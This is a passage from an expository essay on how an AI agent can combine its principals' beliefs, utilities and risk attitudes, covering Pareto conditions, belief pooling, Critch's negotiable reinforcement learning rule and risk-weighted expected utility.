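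Mongin concludes more broadly that even agreement for shared reasons does not always settle what a better-informed observer should do. He considers a principle that requires respecting unanimous preferences only when people also agree on the underlying probabilities and utilities. He shows that an observer who maximises expected utility and follows this principle must also respect unanimous judgements that one event is more likely than another. The urn example shows that respecting such judgements can be a mistake.

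### Bets and shared risks

People seldom agree on exact probabilities, so the 2004 condition applies to few real agreements. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, proposed a test that covers more. One option *no-betting-Pareto dominates* another if everyone the choice affects prefers it and there is some single set of probabilities under which they would all still prefer it.

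In one of their examples, Ann thinks the probability that oil will be above $100 a barrel in a year is 2/3, Bill thinks it is 1/3, and each bets a dollar. The bet fails the test because one side's gain is the other's loss, so no shared belief could make both expect to gain.

In another example, Agnes is 90% sure that her start-up will succeed but won't risk the $1 million it needs. Barry, an investor who gives it only a 30% chance, puts up the money in return for half of the $10 million profit. With his 30% estimate, his expected gain is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. The deal is worthwhile for him at any chance above 1/6, and Agnes gains if there is any chance of success, so many shared beliefs would justify the deal and its appeal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

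This draws the line in a better place than Mongin's argument, which he applies even where nothing is uncertain. One of his examples is two groups who both want a bridge with two known effects, although each group likes only one of them. By that standard, if a person who likes apples and a person who likes bananas agree to swap fruit for different reasons, their agreement gives no reason to let them swap. Gilboa and colleagues answer that at least one of two incompatible beliefs must be wrong, while tastes cannot be.

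An agent that arranges deals for several principals could use this test to refuse a pure bet between them. It would not need to know their beliefs, because the test requires only that some shared belief would make the deal attractive to everyone involved. That belief may lie outside the range of their actual beliefs, since they could all be wrong.

The test detects agreements that depend on disagreement about the facts, but not agreements that depend on everyone being too optimistic, so it gives an expert much less freedom in the second case. The patient prefers operating at any chance of success above 0.6 and the eager surgical system at any chance above 0.3, so a shared belief of 0.7 would justify the operation to both. The operation therefore passes, and an agent bound to respect every agreement that passes could not decline on the grounds that its own estimate is 0.4. Agnes and Barry's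 deal would also pass even if an expert gave the company a 5% chance, at which Barry should expect to lose $0.7 million.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) discusses a condition, adapted from earlier work, that requires a decision rule to respect an agreement only if each party would still hold to it under every other party's beliefs. If the agent counts as a party, the combined rule always satisfies this condition, because it follows the principal's preference under the agent's beliefs.

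### When beliefs are ranges

All these conditions treat each belief as a single number. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, allow each person a set of probabilities she considers plausible. She *unambiguously* prefers one act to another if the first has higher expected utility under every probability in her set.

In one example, the French government puts the chance that the world will warm by 4°C under some climate policy at 10–50%, and the British government puts it at 40–60%. If the European Commission must respect every unambiguous preference that the two governments share, it may use only the probabilities that both consider plausible, 40–50%. More generally, society may use only probabilities within the range of every person whose utilities it gives any weight.

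Under the combined rule, only the principal's utilities count, so this condition allows the agent to narrow her range of probabilities but not to go outside it. Suppose she puts the chance of success between 0.5 and 0.9. Operating is then worth between 50 and 90 to her, and declining is worth 60, so she has no unambiguous preference. An agent that puts the chance at 0.55 may decline. An agent that puts it at 0.4 would violate the condition in some choices. For example, it would prefer a known 0.45 chance of a prize to winning the prize only if the operation succeeds, while she unambiguously prefers the opposite.

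If two people's probability ranges do not overlap, society can respect all their unambiguous agreements only by giving no weight to someone's utilities. Danan and colleagues therefore also propose a *common-taste* condition, which applies only to acts whose outcomes have the same utilities for everyone, up to the choice of zero and unit. Society may then use any weighted average of probabilities that somebody considers plausible. If the French range were 10–30%, the Commission could still use anything from 10% to 60%.

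This condition allows an agent that counts as a party to use its own 0.4, whatever the principal believes, but it does not favor 0.4 over 0.8 or anything in between. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) notes that an earlier proposal, which ranks one policy above another only if it is better under every belief in the range, is a special case and leaves many policies unranked. For beliefs from 0.4 to 0.8, operating is worth between 40 and 80, so a planner following that proposal could not rank it against declining, which is worth 60.

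Kurata and Nakamura point out that people also convey something when they withhold judgement. Their *dual* of the usual condition requires that if nobody judges one option to be at least as good as another, society must not judge it so either. In its full form, the dual leads to a new impossibility even when everyone has the same beliefs. Suppose Ann and Bob both put the chance of state A between 0.2 and 0.8. A reform would give Ann 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and would give Bob the reverse, while the status quo gives both 0. Neither judges the status quo to be at least as good, because the reform is worth 10 to Ann if the chance of A is 0.8 and 10 to Bob if it is 0.2. But their average utility from the reform is −20 in both states, so a society that weights them equally should judge the status quo to be at least as good, which the dual forbids.

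Kurata and Nakamura therefore limit the dual to acts on which tastes agree. The restricted condition requires that, for every combination of one plausible probability from each person, society must keep some weighted average of them. This stops an expert from hiding its own doubts. Suppose the principal's range for the probability that the operation would succeed is 0.7 to 0.9, the agent's is 0.3 to 0.5, and the agent uses only the midpoint of its range, 0.4. The agent would then judge a known 0.45 chance of a prize to be better than a bet that wins the prize if the operation would succeed. The principal thinks the opposite, and the agent's full range leaves the question open, so neither party has made that judgement. The combined rule meets the condition if the agent keeps its whole range.

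*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) extends the idea from beliefs to values. It assumes known probabilities and gives each person a set of utility functions. For every combination of one function from each person, society's set must include some weighted sum of them. Suppose a couple both think that declining an operation might be worth anything from 30 to 60, and everyone accepts a 0.4 chance of success, so that operating is worth 40. An agent that settled on the midpoint of 45 would decline, although neither of them judges declining to be at least as good. The agent may supply the 0.4, but it must not resolve the couple's indecision about their own values.

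### Pooling beliefs before and after new evidence

Averaging several people's beliefs can cause problems when they learn something. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows this with a variant of the duel in which the second gentleman does not mind dying. The first man gives probability 0.85 to being the stronger, 0.05 to the second man being stronger, and 0.10 to the second man having a better weapon. The second man gives the same three possibilities 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. Averaging their utilities makes a duel worth 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. Both men then learn that neither has a better weapon.

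*Linear pooling* averages the parties' probabilities. *Geometric pooling* raises each party's probability for a state to the power of that party's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1 across the states. The table shows what the duel is worth to the group under each method with equal weights.

| Method | Before the news | After it, if the group updates its pooled beliefs | After it, if each man updates and they pool again |
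|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.75 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Geometric | −0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With linear pooling, whether the group should fight depends on whether it updates before or after pooling. Geometric pooling gives the same answer either way. Dietrich proves that a rule must add up utilities and pool beliefs geometrically if its answer never depends on this order, it responds continuously to people's preferences, and it respects unanimity when everyone has identical beliefs. The theorem covers any number of states except two.

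He demands so little respect for unanimity because people may also agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. Some people may believe that Brexit would harm the economy because they think government advisers said so and told the truth, while others believe it because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. Nehring's two investors likewise reach 0.09 for opposite reasons. Linear pooling over the four possible results of the two events keeps their 0.09, while geometric pooling raises it to 0.25.

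Linear pooling does have the advantage of not depending on how finely we divide the states. If we merge the two states in which the second gentleman would win, geometric pooling changes the first gentleman's chance of winning from 0.504 to 0.5, while linear pooling gives 0.5 either way. Dietrich replies that people's own probabilities also shift when someone describes the possibilities in more detail, so linear pooling is not stable in practice either.

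The combined rule is a special case of both methods in which the agent's probabilities get all the weight. It therefore responds correctly to evidence that everyone receives. But Dietrich shows that everyone's beliefs need positive weight if the group must also respond correctly to evidence that only one party receives. A patient who remembers recovering easily from a similar operation has evidence of this kind, and the combined rule doesn't take it into account unless she tells the agent. With equal weights, geometric pooling of her 0.8 and the agent's 0.4 gives 0.62, which is just enough to operate.

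### Averages that no expert may dominate

Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, also fixes the weights. His rule rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, adds them up, and averages the beliefs equally. He derives it from six conditions. The combined rule breaks two of them, that everyone is treated alike and that nobody may impose a belief on society. Dropping equal treatment would allow an expert's beliefs to have far more weight than anyone else's, but never all the weight.

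The rule also averages only the beliefs of those who care about some outcome. An agent with no goals has no preferences, so its 0.4 does not count, and the patient operates on her own 0.8. The eager surgical system has preferences, so its 0.4 is averaged equally with her 0.8 to give 0.6. Declining is worth 45 on the averaged utilities, and the decision is again to operate. Because the rule rescales everyone's utilities to the same range, an agent with only a slight interest in the result would have as much say as the patient.

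## Judging each person's interests by that person's own beliefs

A designer can keep ex ante Pareto in full by giving up the idea that a group has one set of beliefs. The system calculates each person's expected utility with that person's own probabilities, then takes a weighted average of the results. The patient expects 80 from operating and 60 from declining, and the eager surgical system expects 40 and 30. With equal weights, operating is worth 60 and declining 45. Any other weights also favour operating, because both parties prefer it.

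Recent theorems make this approach more attractive by showing that letting the group's beliefs be imprecise does not help much. Nakamura notes that even slight differences between people's beliefs can force a planner who respects every shared preference to rank everything by one person's preferences. Kurata and Nakamura show that a society that obeys both the usual Pareto condition and their dual of it can respect everyone only if everyone has the same single prior.

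The idea is old in economics. In *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967), Robert Wilson studied a syndicate that pays dividends over time. In the special case he solved, the syndicate acts like one person whose probabilities and attitude to risk can be calculated from its members' by explicit formulae.

### Critch's rule

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what this approach requires of a machine that observes and acts over time. Two principals, such as a couple buying a household robot or two countries sharing a powerful AI system, agree on the machine's policy before it starts. They have different utilities and different beliefs about how the world works, and each has already taken the other's beliefs into account. The policy they choose must be Pareto-optimal.

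Critch proved that at each step such a machine takes the action with the highest value of

w₁ P₁(o | a) E₁[U₁] + w₂ P₂(o | a) E₂[U₂]

w₁ and w₂ are the weights the principals start with. P₁(o | a) is the probability the first principal had assigned to everything the machine has observed so far, given what it did. E₁[U₁] is the utility she would expect from the action after updating her own beliefs on those observations. The second principal's terms are defined the same way. Each expectation assumes that the machine will follow the same rule later, so a program has to calculate the policy backwards from the last step.

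The derivation has two parts. First, the machine can toss a coin at the start to choose between any two policies, so the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex region. Every point on the region's Pareto-optimal edge maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities. Second, we can split each principal's expectation according to what the machine might observe. With a single observation o, the weighted sum is

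w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] = Σ (w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o])

where Σ adds up over the possible observations. What the machine does after seeing o affects only the term for o, so it maximises the whole sum by maximising each term separately. Repeating this step for each later observation gives the rule. If the principals share the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and the rule becomes Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

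### A bet on a cake

Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0, and neither cares about its colour. The cake will be either red or green. Alice gives red a probability of 0.9, and Bob gives it 0.3. This is Critch's example, with Bob's probability changed from 0.1 to 0.3.

The weights start at 0.5 each. If the cake is red, the robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.3, giving 0.45 and 0.15, a ratio of 3 to 1. The table rescales the weights to add up to 1.

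| Cake | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | All to Alice | Split | All to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.75 | 0.25 | 22.5 | 20 | 7.5 |
| Green | 0.125 | 0.875 | 3.75 | 20 | 26.25 |

Alice therefore gets the whole cake if it is red, and Bob gets it if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy and Bob expects 0.7 × 30 = 21, while each would expect only 20 from a robot that always split the cake. No robot with fixed weights can do as well for both. Such a robot always splits the cake if each weight is between one-third and two-thirds, and with any other weights at least one of Alice and Bob expects 20 or less.

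The colour matters to the robot only because Alice and Bob disagree about it, so the policy amounts to a bet between them. Critch describes the machine as settling such a bet at every step, leaving no other bet that both would want and that it could settle.

Each of them also expects to gain influence. Alice believes her weight will be 0.75 with probability 0.9 and 0.125 with probability 0.1, for an average of 0.69. Bob also expects his weight to average 0.69.

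The post *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* points out that the weights change as they would if the principals bet them by the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of one's money to bet. In effect, Alice stakes 0.45 of her 0.5 weight on red and 0.05 on green, while Bob stakes 0.15 on red and 0.35 on green. If the cake is red, they divide the whole pot in proportion to their stakes on red, which is again 3 to 1.

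A selfish bettor would not stake influence this way. Raising Alice's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 would gain her nothing, because the robot would still split the cake, but raising it above two-thirds would get her all of it, so she would care only about crossing such thresholds. According to the post, the bets make sense because they keep the policy Pareto-optimal for the group, even when a particular bet would not appeal to the person making it.

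The theorem does not determine the starting weights. A policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob is also Pareto-optimal, so Alice and Bob still have to bargain over the weights. Neither will agree to less than they could get without a deal.

### A hidden coin and a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) used a construction from Critch's paper to compute such a policy. The construction represents each principal's beliefs and utilities as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing everything about its situation. It then combines the two processes into a third.

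In the third process, a hidden coin toss decides at the start which principal is right. With probability w₁, the world works as the first principal believes and her utilities count; otherwise, with probability w₂, the second principal's beliefs and utilities apply. As the agent observes more, it updates the probabilities of the two outcomes by Bayes' rule, multiplying each starting weight by the probability the corresponding principal had given to the observations. An agent that maximises expected utility in this process therefore follows Critch's rule.

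The coin also explains how the rule avoids Mongin's impossibility theorem. The theorem assumes state-independent utilities, but here the coin is part of the state, and the value of giving Alice the cake depends on how the coin landed. Critch admits that the coin is a fiction that ties how the world works to whose values are correct.

Desai and colleagues tested the method in FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent crosses a grid. The first principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ice was slippery, giving each move a 0.2 chance of taking the agent to the wrong square. The researchers calculated an approximate policy using 331 sample points for the agent's beliefs.

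When they ran it on a grid where every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each success multiplied the ratio of the first principal's weight to the second's by 1/0.8, or 1.25. After eight successes had raised this ratio about sixfold, the agent turned towards goal 1. On a slippery grid, its first move went wrong. The first principal had thought this impossible, so her weight fell to 0 and the agent went to goal 2.

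The researchers also estimated the losing principal's expected reward at each point by simulating 100 runs from there under that principal's beliefs. The second principal's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. The first principal's collapsed as soon as the agent slipped. A principal who sees her expected reward drop like this may be tempted to end the cooperation.

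In the experiment, the agent behaved as the theorem predicts, but the test involved one small grid and two invented principals. In NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2018), one referee objected to the term "reinforcement learning" because the agent plans from models it already has and doesn't learn from rewards.

### With one principal

With a single principal, the rule is to maximise P₁(o | a) E₁[U₁]. The probability of past observations is the same whatever the agent does next, so it makes no difference unless it is zero, as Critch and Russell (2017) note for any single decision-maker in *Servant of Many Masters*. The agent therefore maximises the principal's expected utility by her own beliefs, which is policy alignment. In the running example, the agent operates because she gives success a probability of 0.8, and its own probability of 0.4 does not affect the decision.

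If the probability is zero, something has happened that she thought impossible. Every action then counts as optimal, so the rule gives the agent no guidance.

### Lucky and narrow predictions

One objection is that the rule rewards luck. Even if Bob is right that only 30% of cakes are red, there is a 30% chance that the first one is red, which would triple Alice's weight relative to his. But luck matters less as observations accumulate. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, three of the next ten cakes are red, and neither person's beliefs change, Bob's weight will be about 30,000 times Alice's.

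The rule also favours narrow predictions when they turn out to be right. Suppose Carol is certain that 90% of cakes are red, while Dan starts out thinking every percentage is equally likely and learns from each cake. After nine red cakes out of ten, Dan gives the next cake a 0.83 chance of being red, close to Carol's 0.9, but her weight is 4.3 times his. After 90 red cakes out of 100, his forecast is 0.89 but her weight is 13 times his, because the weights still reflect the forecasts he made early on, when he was uncertain.

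Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found a similar pattern in markets. All else equal, markets favour people who update by Bayes' rule and whose priors allow for the truth. Among these people, markets select by the number of unknowns in each person's model.

A person with narrow beliefs loses influence when those beliefs are wrong. If only five of the first ten cakes had been red, Dan's weight would have been 61 times Carol's. Both would accept these terms in advance, since each expects to do well by them. But a principal who admits that she doesn't know can lose influence to one who guesses confidently and happens to be right.

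### Neglecting one principal

Over a long period, a worse forecaster's weight can shrink towards zero, so the machine almost stops serving that person's values. In Blume and Easley's model, only people's beliefs and how much they discount the future determine who still consumes anything in the long run under a Pareto-optimal allocation, regardless of what they want.

In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2020), Critch raised this problem and said that the theorem was not a recommendation. People might agree to such a machine because it looked good to each of them, and those with false beliefs could end up badly off. Critch compared this to the stock market, where those who predict it best accumulate resources, and described a trade-off between cooperation and fairness.

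A designer could set a minimum weight for each principal, but this would violate ex ante Pareto. If the robot never let Alice's or Bob's weight fall below 0.4, it would always split the cake, and each would expect 20 instead of 27 or 21. Alice and Bob might still prefer the even split. One of the NeurIPS referees argued that people often choose a fair deal over a Pareto-optimal one that is unfair to someone.

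A minimum might also help keep the deal in place. Critch and Russell note that these contracts work only if the principals are still willing to honour them after the bets are settled. If Bob would take the robot away on seeing a red cake, Alice cannot count on her 27.

### Agreements that no shared belief supports

Alice and Bob's agreement is a case of spurious unanimity. If the true chance of red is r, Alice gets 30r on average and Bob gets 30(1 − r). Alice does better than the 20 she would get from splitting the cake only if r is above two-thirds, and Bob does better only if r is below one-third, so they can't both gain. If r is between one-third and two-thirds, both do worse than if they had split the cake. The policy therefore fails the no-betting test proposed by Gilboa and colleagues.

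Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) proved a general version for markets in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*. If two people disagree about the probability of some event, an allocation that gives something to both and is Pareto-optimal by their own beliefs cannot be Pareto-optimal under any single true probability. By their own beliefs, each should get relatively more in the states they think are more likely than the other person does. Under one shared probability, their beliefs would give no reason to divide consumption differently from state to state.

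But the alternative is not always better for both. In the paper's example, one person gives a state a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.4. Trading leaves the first person with 0.6 of the goods in that state and 0.4 in the other, and the second person gets the rest. An equal split is better for both only if the true probability is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Outside that range, one of them does better with the bet. Since nobody knows the true probability, Blume and colleagues favour restrictions on trade that would help under a wide range of possible probabilities.

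Critch defends settling the bets as a way to get people to cooperate at all. Suppose Bob could get something worth 20.5 to him without sharing a robot. He would refuse an agreement to split the cake, which is worth 20 to him, but accept the bet, which he thinks is worth 21. If the principals are two countries and the alternative is an arms race that leaves less time for safety, a deal based partly on a mistake may still be better for both than no deal. This argument is much weaker for a couple who would have shared the robot anyway.

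### When the agent knows more

Suppose the robot has seen the bakery's records and knows that half of the cakes are red. By its probability, the bet is worth 15 each to Alice and Bob, and splitting the cake is worth 20 each. If the robot splits the cake, it overrides their shared preference for the bet, but if it follows Critch's rule, each of them loses 5 on average. As long as they keep their beliefs, no design can both follow that preference and act on what the robot knows.

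In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) argues against Desai and colleagues that when the agent has better information than the principals, the principals' bargain is worse for them as a group. Pitis suggests trying to unify the probabilities first. Desai and colleagues' rule does use what the agent observes, but only as each principal would interpret it.

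The best reply is to pool information before agreeing on a policy. If the robot shows Alice and Bob the records and both adopt a probability of 0.5, they will agree to split the cake. Critch's theorem assumes that they have already pooled their information and still disagree. If Alice knows that Bob has already seen the cake, she should not bet against him about its colour. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her starting weight in exchange for what he knows, but he has no procedure for this. He told Filan that information sharing was "completely missing from the paper".

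In the same interview, Critch said that when people discuss an apparently persistent disagreement for longer, they always find some confusion, miscommunication or difference in information. If that is right, the theorem's assumption rarely holds in practice, and a machine built too early would settle bets that rest on misunderstandings.

Principals who still disagree can give the agent's forecasts some weight in their own beliefs. Suppose the patient thinks her own 0.8 and the agent's 0.4 are equally likely to come from the right model of her illness. Her overall probability is then 0.6, and it falls whenever new evidence fits the agent's model better. Critch's rule would use that probability, so the agent's knowledge affects the decision to the extent that she trusts it.

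Pooling also depends on honesty, which the rule does not guarantee. One NeurIPS referee thought the rule would discourage lying, because a principal gains by supplying a model that predicts well. Critch was less sure, and the cake example supports his doubt. Suppose Alice actually gives red a probability of 0.58 and Bob still gives it 0.3. If she reports 0.58, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour, and her expected utility is 20. If she claims 0.62, her weight after a red cake is just over two-thirds, so she gets all of it, while the robot still splits a green one. Her expected utility rises to 25.8 by her real beliefs, and Bob's is only 14 by his.

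*Policy Aggregation* (2024), a more recent paper on serving many people at once, instead assumes that everyone shares one model of how actions change the world, and treats differences in belief as part of each person's reward function. It also avoids simply adding up the rewards, since each person's scale is arbitrary. An agent could use its own forecasts as the shared model. But a false belief inside someone's reward function would remain whatever the agent observed, whereas under Critch's rule that person's beliefs would change with the evidence.

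## Risk and ambiguity attitudes that are neither belief nor utility

Critch's rule, Harsanyi's sum and the combined rule all multiply utilities by probabilities and add up the results. This averaging assumes an attitude to risk that the principal may not share. Suppose the patient and the agent agree that the operation has a 0.7 chance of success. She still values success at 100, declining at 60 and failure at 0. The combined rule recommends operating, because the operation's expected utility is 70 and declining gives 60. She may prefer to decline, because she gives a failed operation more weight than its 30% probability.

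*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as highly as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have an even chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant and are sure of getting one at the mediocre restaurant. Nate tries for the fashionable restaurant, but Kate prefers the certain table. An assistant that booked for Kate using only her utilities and the probabilities would try for the fashionable restaurant, contrary to her preference.

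### Risk aversion as curved utility

Expected utility theory can describe caution. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma 2022) gives the example of someone who prefers £100 for certain to an even chance of £300, although the gamble pays £150 on average. If her utility is the square root of the amount, the £100 has a utility of 10 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 17.3, or 8.7, so she takes the £100. Her utility curve flattens as the amount grows, as in Bernoulli's example of the ducats. The combined rule automatically accounts for this kind of caution, since it uses her utilities.

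Whether the utility curve can account for all caution depends on what utility is. Thoma distinguishes two interpretations. If utility measures how much a person values an outcome, expected utility theory cannot represent someone who values every unit equally and still avoids risk. If utility is just whatever numbers reproduce a person's preferences, those numbers can reflect any caution, provided the preferences satisfy the theory's axioms.

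Many people's preferences do not fit expected utility theory. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (Neth, 2019) recounts a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. People first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many take the certain million and then the 10% chance of $5 million. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of v. Under expected utility theory, the first choice means that 1 is more than 0.89 + 0.1v, so 0.1v is less than 0.11. The second means that 0.1v is more than 0.11, so no value of v fits both choices.

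Curved utility also gives strange results when the stakes change. Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* cites a 2000 theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich she was. If curved utility were the whole explanation, she would also have to turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all, which few people would do.

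### Buchak's risk function

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational decision has a third component besides probabilities and utilities. Her theory, which Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, summarises, is *risk-weighted expected utility*. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which is guaranteed, and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that improvement. If an act's outcomes have utilities u₁ to uₙ, from worst to best, its value is

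REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

where Pᵢ is the probability of outcome i or something better. The function r is 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, and never falls as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r bends below that line, as r(p) = p² does, improvements that are less than certain count for less than their probability, and the person is cautious.

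In Buchak's example, someone can keep a dull job worth 4 or join a start-up. The start-up has a 0.2 chance of an outcome worth 1, a 0.5 chance of 4, a 0.29 chance of 6 and a 0.01 chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, just above the dull job's 4. With r(p) = p², its value is 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or 3.10, so a cautious person keeps the job.

With the same function, the operation is worth 0.7² × 100 = 49 to the patient, so she declines. Squaring makes an act worth the average of the worse of two independent tries, and two independent operations would both succeed with a probability of 0.49. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) describes Buchak's rule by giving each outcome a weight that depends on its own probability and on the probability of something strictly better. Here failure has a probability of 0.3 but a weight of 0.51. The same function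 also fits the choices in Allais's problem if $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much as $1 million.

Critics of the theory argue that it recommends odd behaviour over time. A risk-weighted patient may refuse free information, which by Good's theorem an expected-utility maximiser never has reason to do. Suppose the chance of success is 0.7, so she plans to decline the operation, which is worth 60. The agent offers a free scan that is equally likely to raise the chance to 0.8 or lower it to 0.6. She would have the operation at 0.8, since 64 is more than 60, and decline it at 0.6. Before the scan, she therefore has a 0.4 chance of success, a 0.5 chance of declining and a 0.1 chance of failure. This is worth 0.9² × 60 + 0.4² × 40 = 55, less than the 60 from declining now, so she would rather not have the scan.

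Buchak maintains that no argument of this kind shows that only expected-utility maximisers are rational. Neth sets aside the question of who is rational, because a theory that aims to measure real people's beliefs has to fit the preferences they have. A designer can't set it aside entirely, because a system that copied the patient's caution would serve her badly if that caution is a mistake she would want corrected.

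### Mistaking caution for utility

Her caution can also distort the utilities. Suppose a designer uses the standard gamble and asks what known chance of success would make operating as good as declining. She answers 0.775, because 0.775² is 0.6. The designer assumes she maximises expected utility, and so records a utility of 77.5 for declining.

This correctly predicts her choices between declining and the full operation, because both the designer's model and her own rule favor operating only when the chance of success is above 0.775. The model fails when an act has a middling outcome. The milder operation in the table is worth 85 to her if it succeeds and 40 if it fails, but the standard gamble would record these values as 92.2 and 63.2.

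| Choice | Her own rule | The designer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Full operation at a 0.7 chance, or declining | 49 against 60: she declines | 70 against 77.5: decline |
| An even chance of declining or a successful operation, or a 0.86 chance of success and otherwise failure | 70 against 74: she takes the 0.86 chance | 88.7 against 86: take the even chance |
| Milder operation at a 0.6 chance, or declining | 56.2 against 60: she declines | 80.6 against 77.5: operate |

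Recording the 60 correctly doesn't solve the problem if the system still averages, because it would choose the full operation at 0.7. The system needs her risk function as well as her utilities.

The expert's betting odds can't directly provide her probability. In Neth's example, Bob values money linearly and knows that a coin is fair, but will pay at most 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar on heads. Someone who treated his betting odds as his probability would conclude that he thinks heads has a 10% chance. The bet reveals only r(p), which combines his belief with his attitude to risk.

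Neth shows how to separate a person's probabilities from her risk function when her utilities are already known. The first step is to find an event for which she is indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. She must give that event a probability of 0.5, whatever her risk function, because even a cautious person prefers the prize on the likelier side. The next step is to find a certain outcome she values as much as a bet on the event. If the bet's prize is worth 100 to her and the certain outcome is worth 25, then r(0.5) is 0.25. Lotteries with more tickets give other values of r. The agent's probability can then go into her own formula. At 0.8, the operation would be worth 64 and the system would operate.

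A designer can also test whether the extra work is necessary by asking the patient what chance of a successful operation is as good as a coin toss between declining the operation and having it succeed. Someone who really valued declining at 77.5 and maximised expected utility would say 0.89, but this patient would say 0.84.

Systems that learn from behaviour rarely make such a check. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that machine learning usually models people as exponentially more likely to choose an option as its expected utility rises. This model allows for random mistakes but not for consistent caution, so the caution gets built into the learned utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that rational people need not maximise expected utility.

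### Unknown probabilities

In all these cases, the probability was known. Kurata and Nakamura define *ambiguity* as the absence of objective, precise information about the true probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people treat it differently from ordinary risk. One of his urns holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

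The first preference implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse. A risk function r cannot explain this pattern, because when two bets offer the same prize, someone using r always prefers the bet on the more likely event. People seem instead to prefer bets whose odds they know, a tendency economists call *ambiguity aversion*.

Suppose the agent reports that the operation's chance of success is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8. Its expected utility is then between 50 and 80. Economists have proposed several ways to act on such a range:

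- *Maxmin*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, values an act by its lowest expected utility under any probability in the range.
- *Alpha-maxmin* takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities, with weight α on the lowest.
- The *smooth model*, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, gives each possible probability a weight μ(p). It passes the expected utility at each p through a curve φ and ranks acts by Σ μ(p) φ(EUₚ). If φ flattens as it rises, the person dislikes ambiguity.

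For the smooth model, suppose the patient thinks the true chance is either 0.5 or 0.8 and gives each a weight of one half. The table shows the results converted back to her utility scale.

| Rule | Value of operating | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 50 | decline |
| Alpha-maxmin with α = 1/2 | 65 | operate |
| Smooth model with φ a straight line | 65 | operate |
| Smooth model with φ(x) = log x | 63.2 | operate |
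| Smooth model with φ(x) = −1/x³ | 58.6 | decline |

Under alpha-maxmin, operating is worth 80 − 30α, so she should operate if α is below two-thirds. Even if she and the agent agree on the range and the utilities, the decision still depends on α or φ, which the combined rule does not include.

### Missing evidence or caution

A range of probabilities may exist because nobody has collected some of the evidence. Suppose the chance is 0.8 if the patient's heart is strong and 0.5 if it is weak, and nobody has checked. With equal weights, operating now is worth 65. If she were tested first, she would have the operation if her heart were strong and decline it if her heart were weak, for an average of (80 + 60) / 2 = 70. The agent should therefore recommend the test if it lowers her utility by less than 5. The agent is responsible for finding out what it can, but once nothing more can be learned,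 the evidence does not determine how much weight the bad end of the range should get, and that choice seems to be hers.

Economists disagree about whether this division is real. Those who doubt it argue that the same choices may fit several combinations of range and attitude, much as they fit several combinations of probability and state-dependent utility. Suppose one patient holds the range 0.5 to 0.8 and gives the worst case a weight of two-thirds, while another holds the range 0.6 to 0.7 and considers only the worst case. For both, a bet that pays 100 if the operation would succeed is worth 60, and a bet that pays 100 if it would fail is worth 30. The two patients would make the same choices among all bets on the operation. Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci suggested in 2004 that we infer a person's range from the preferences that don't change when any third option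 is mixed equally into both alternatives. This method gives 0.6 to 0.7 for both patients, although the first would report 0.5 to 0.8.

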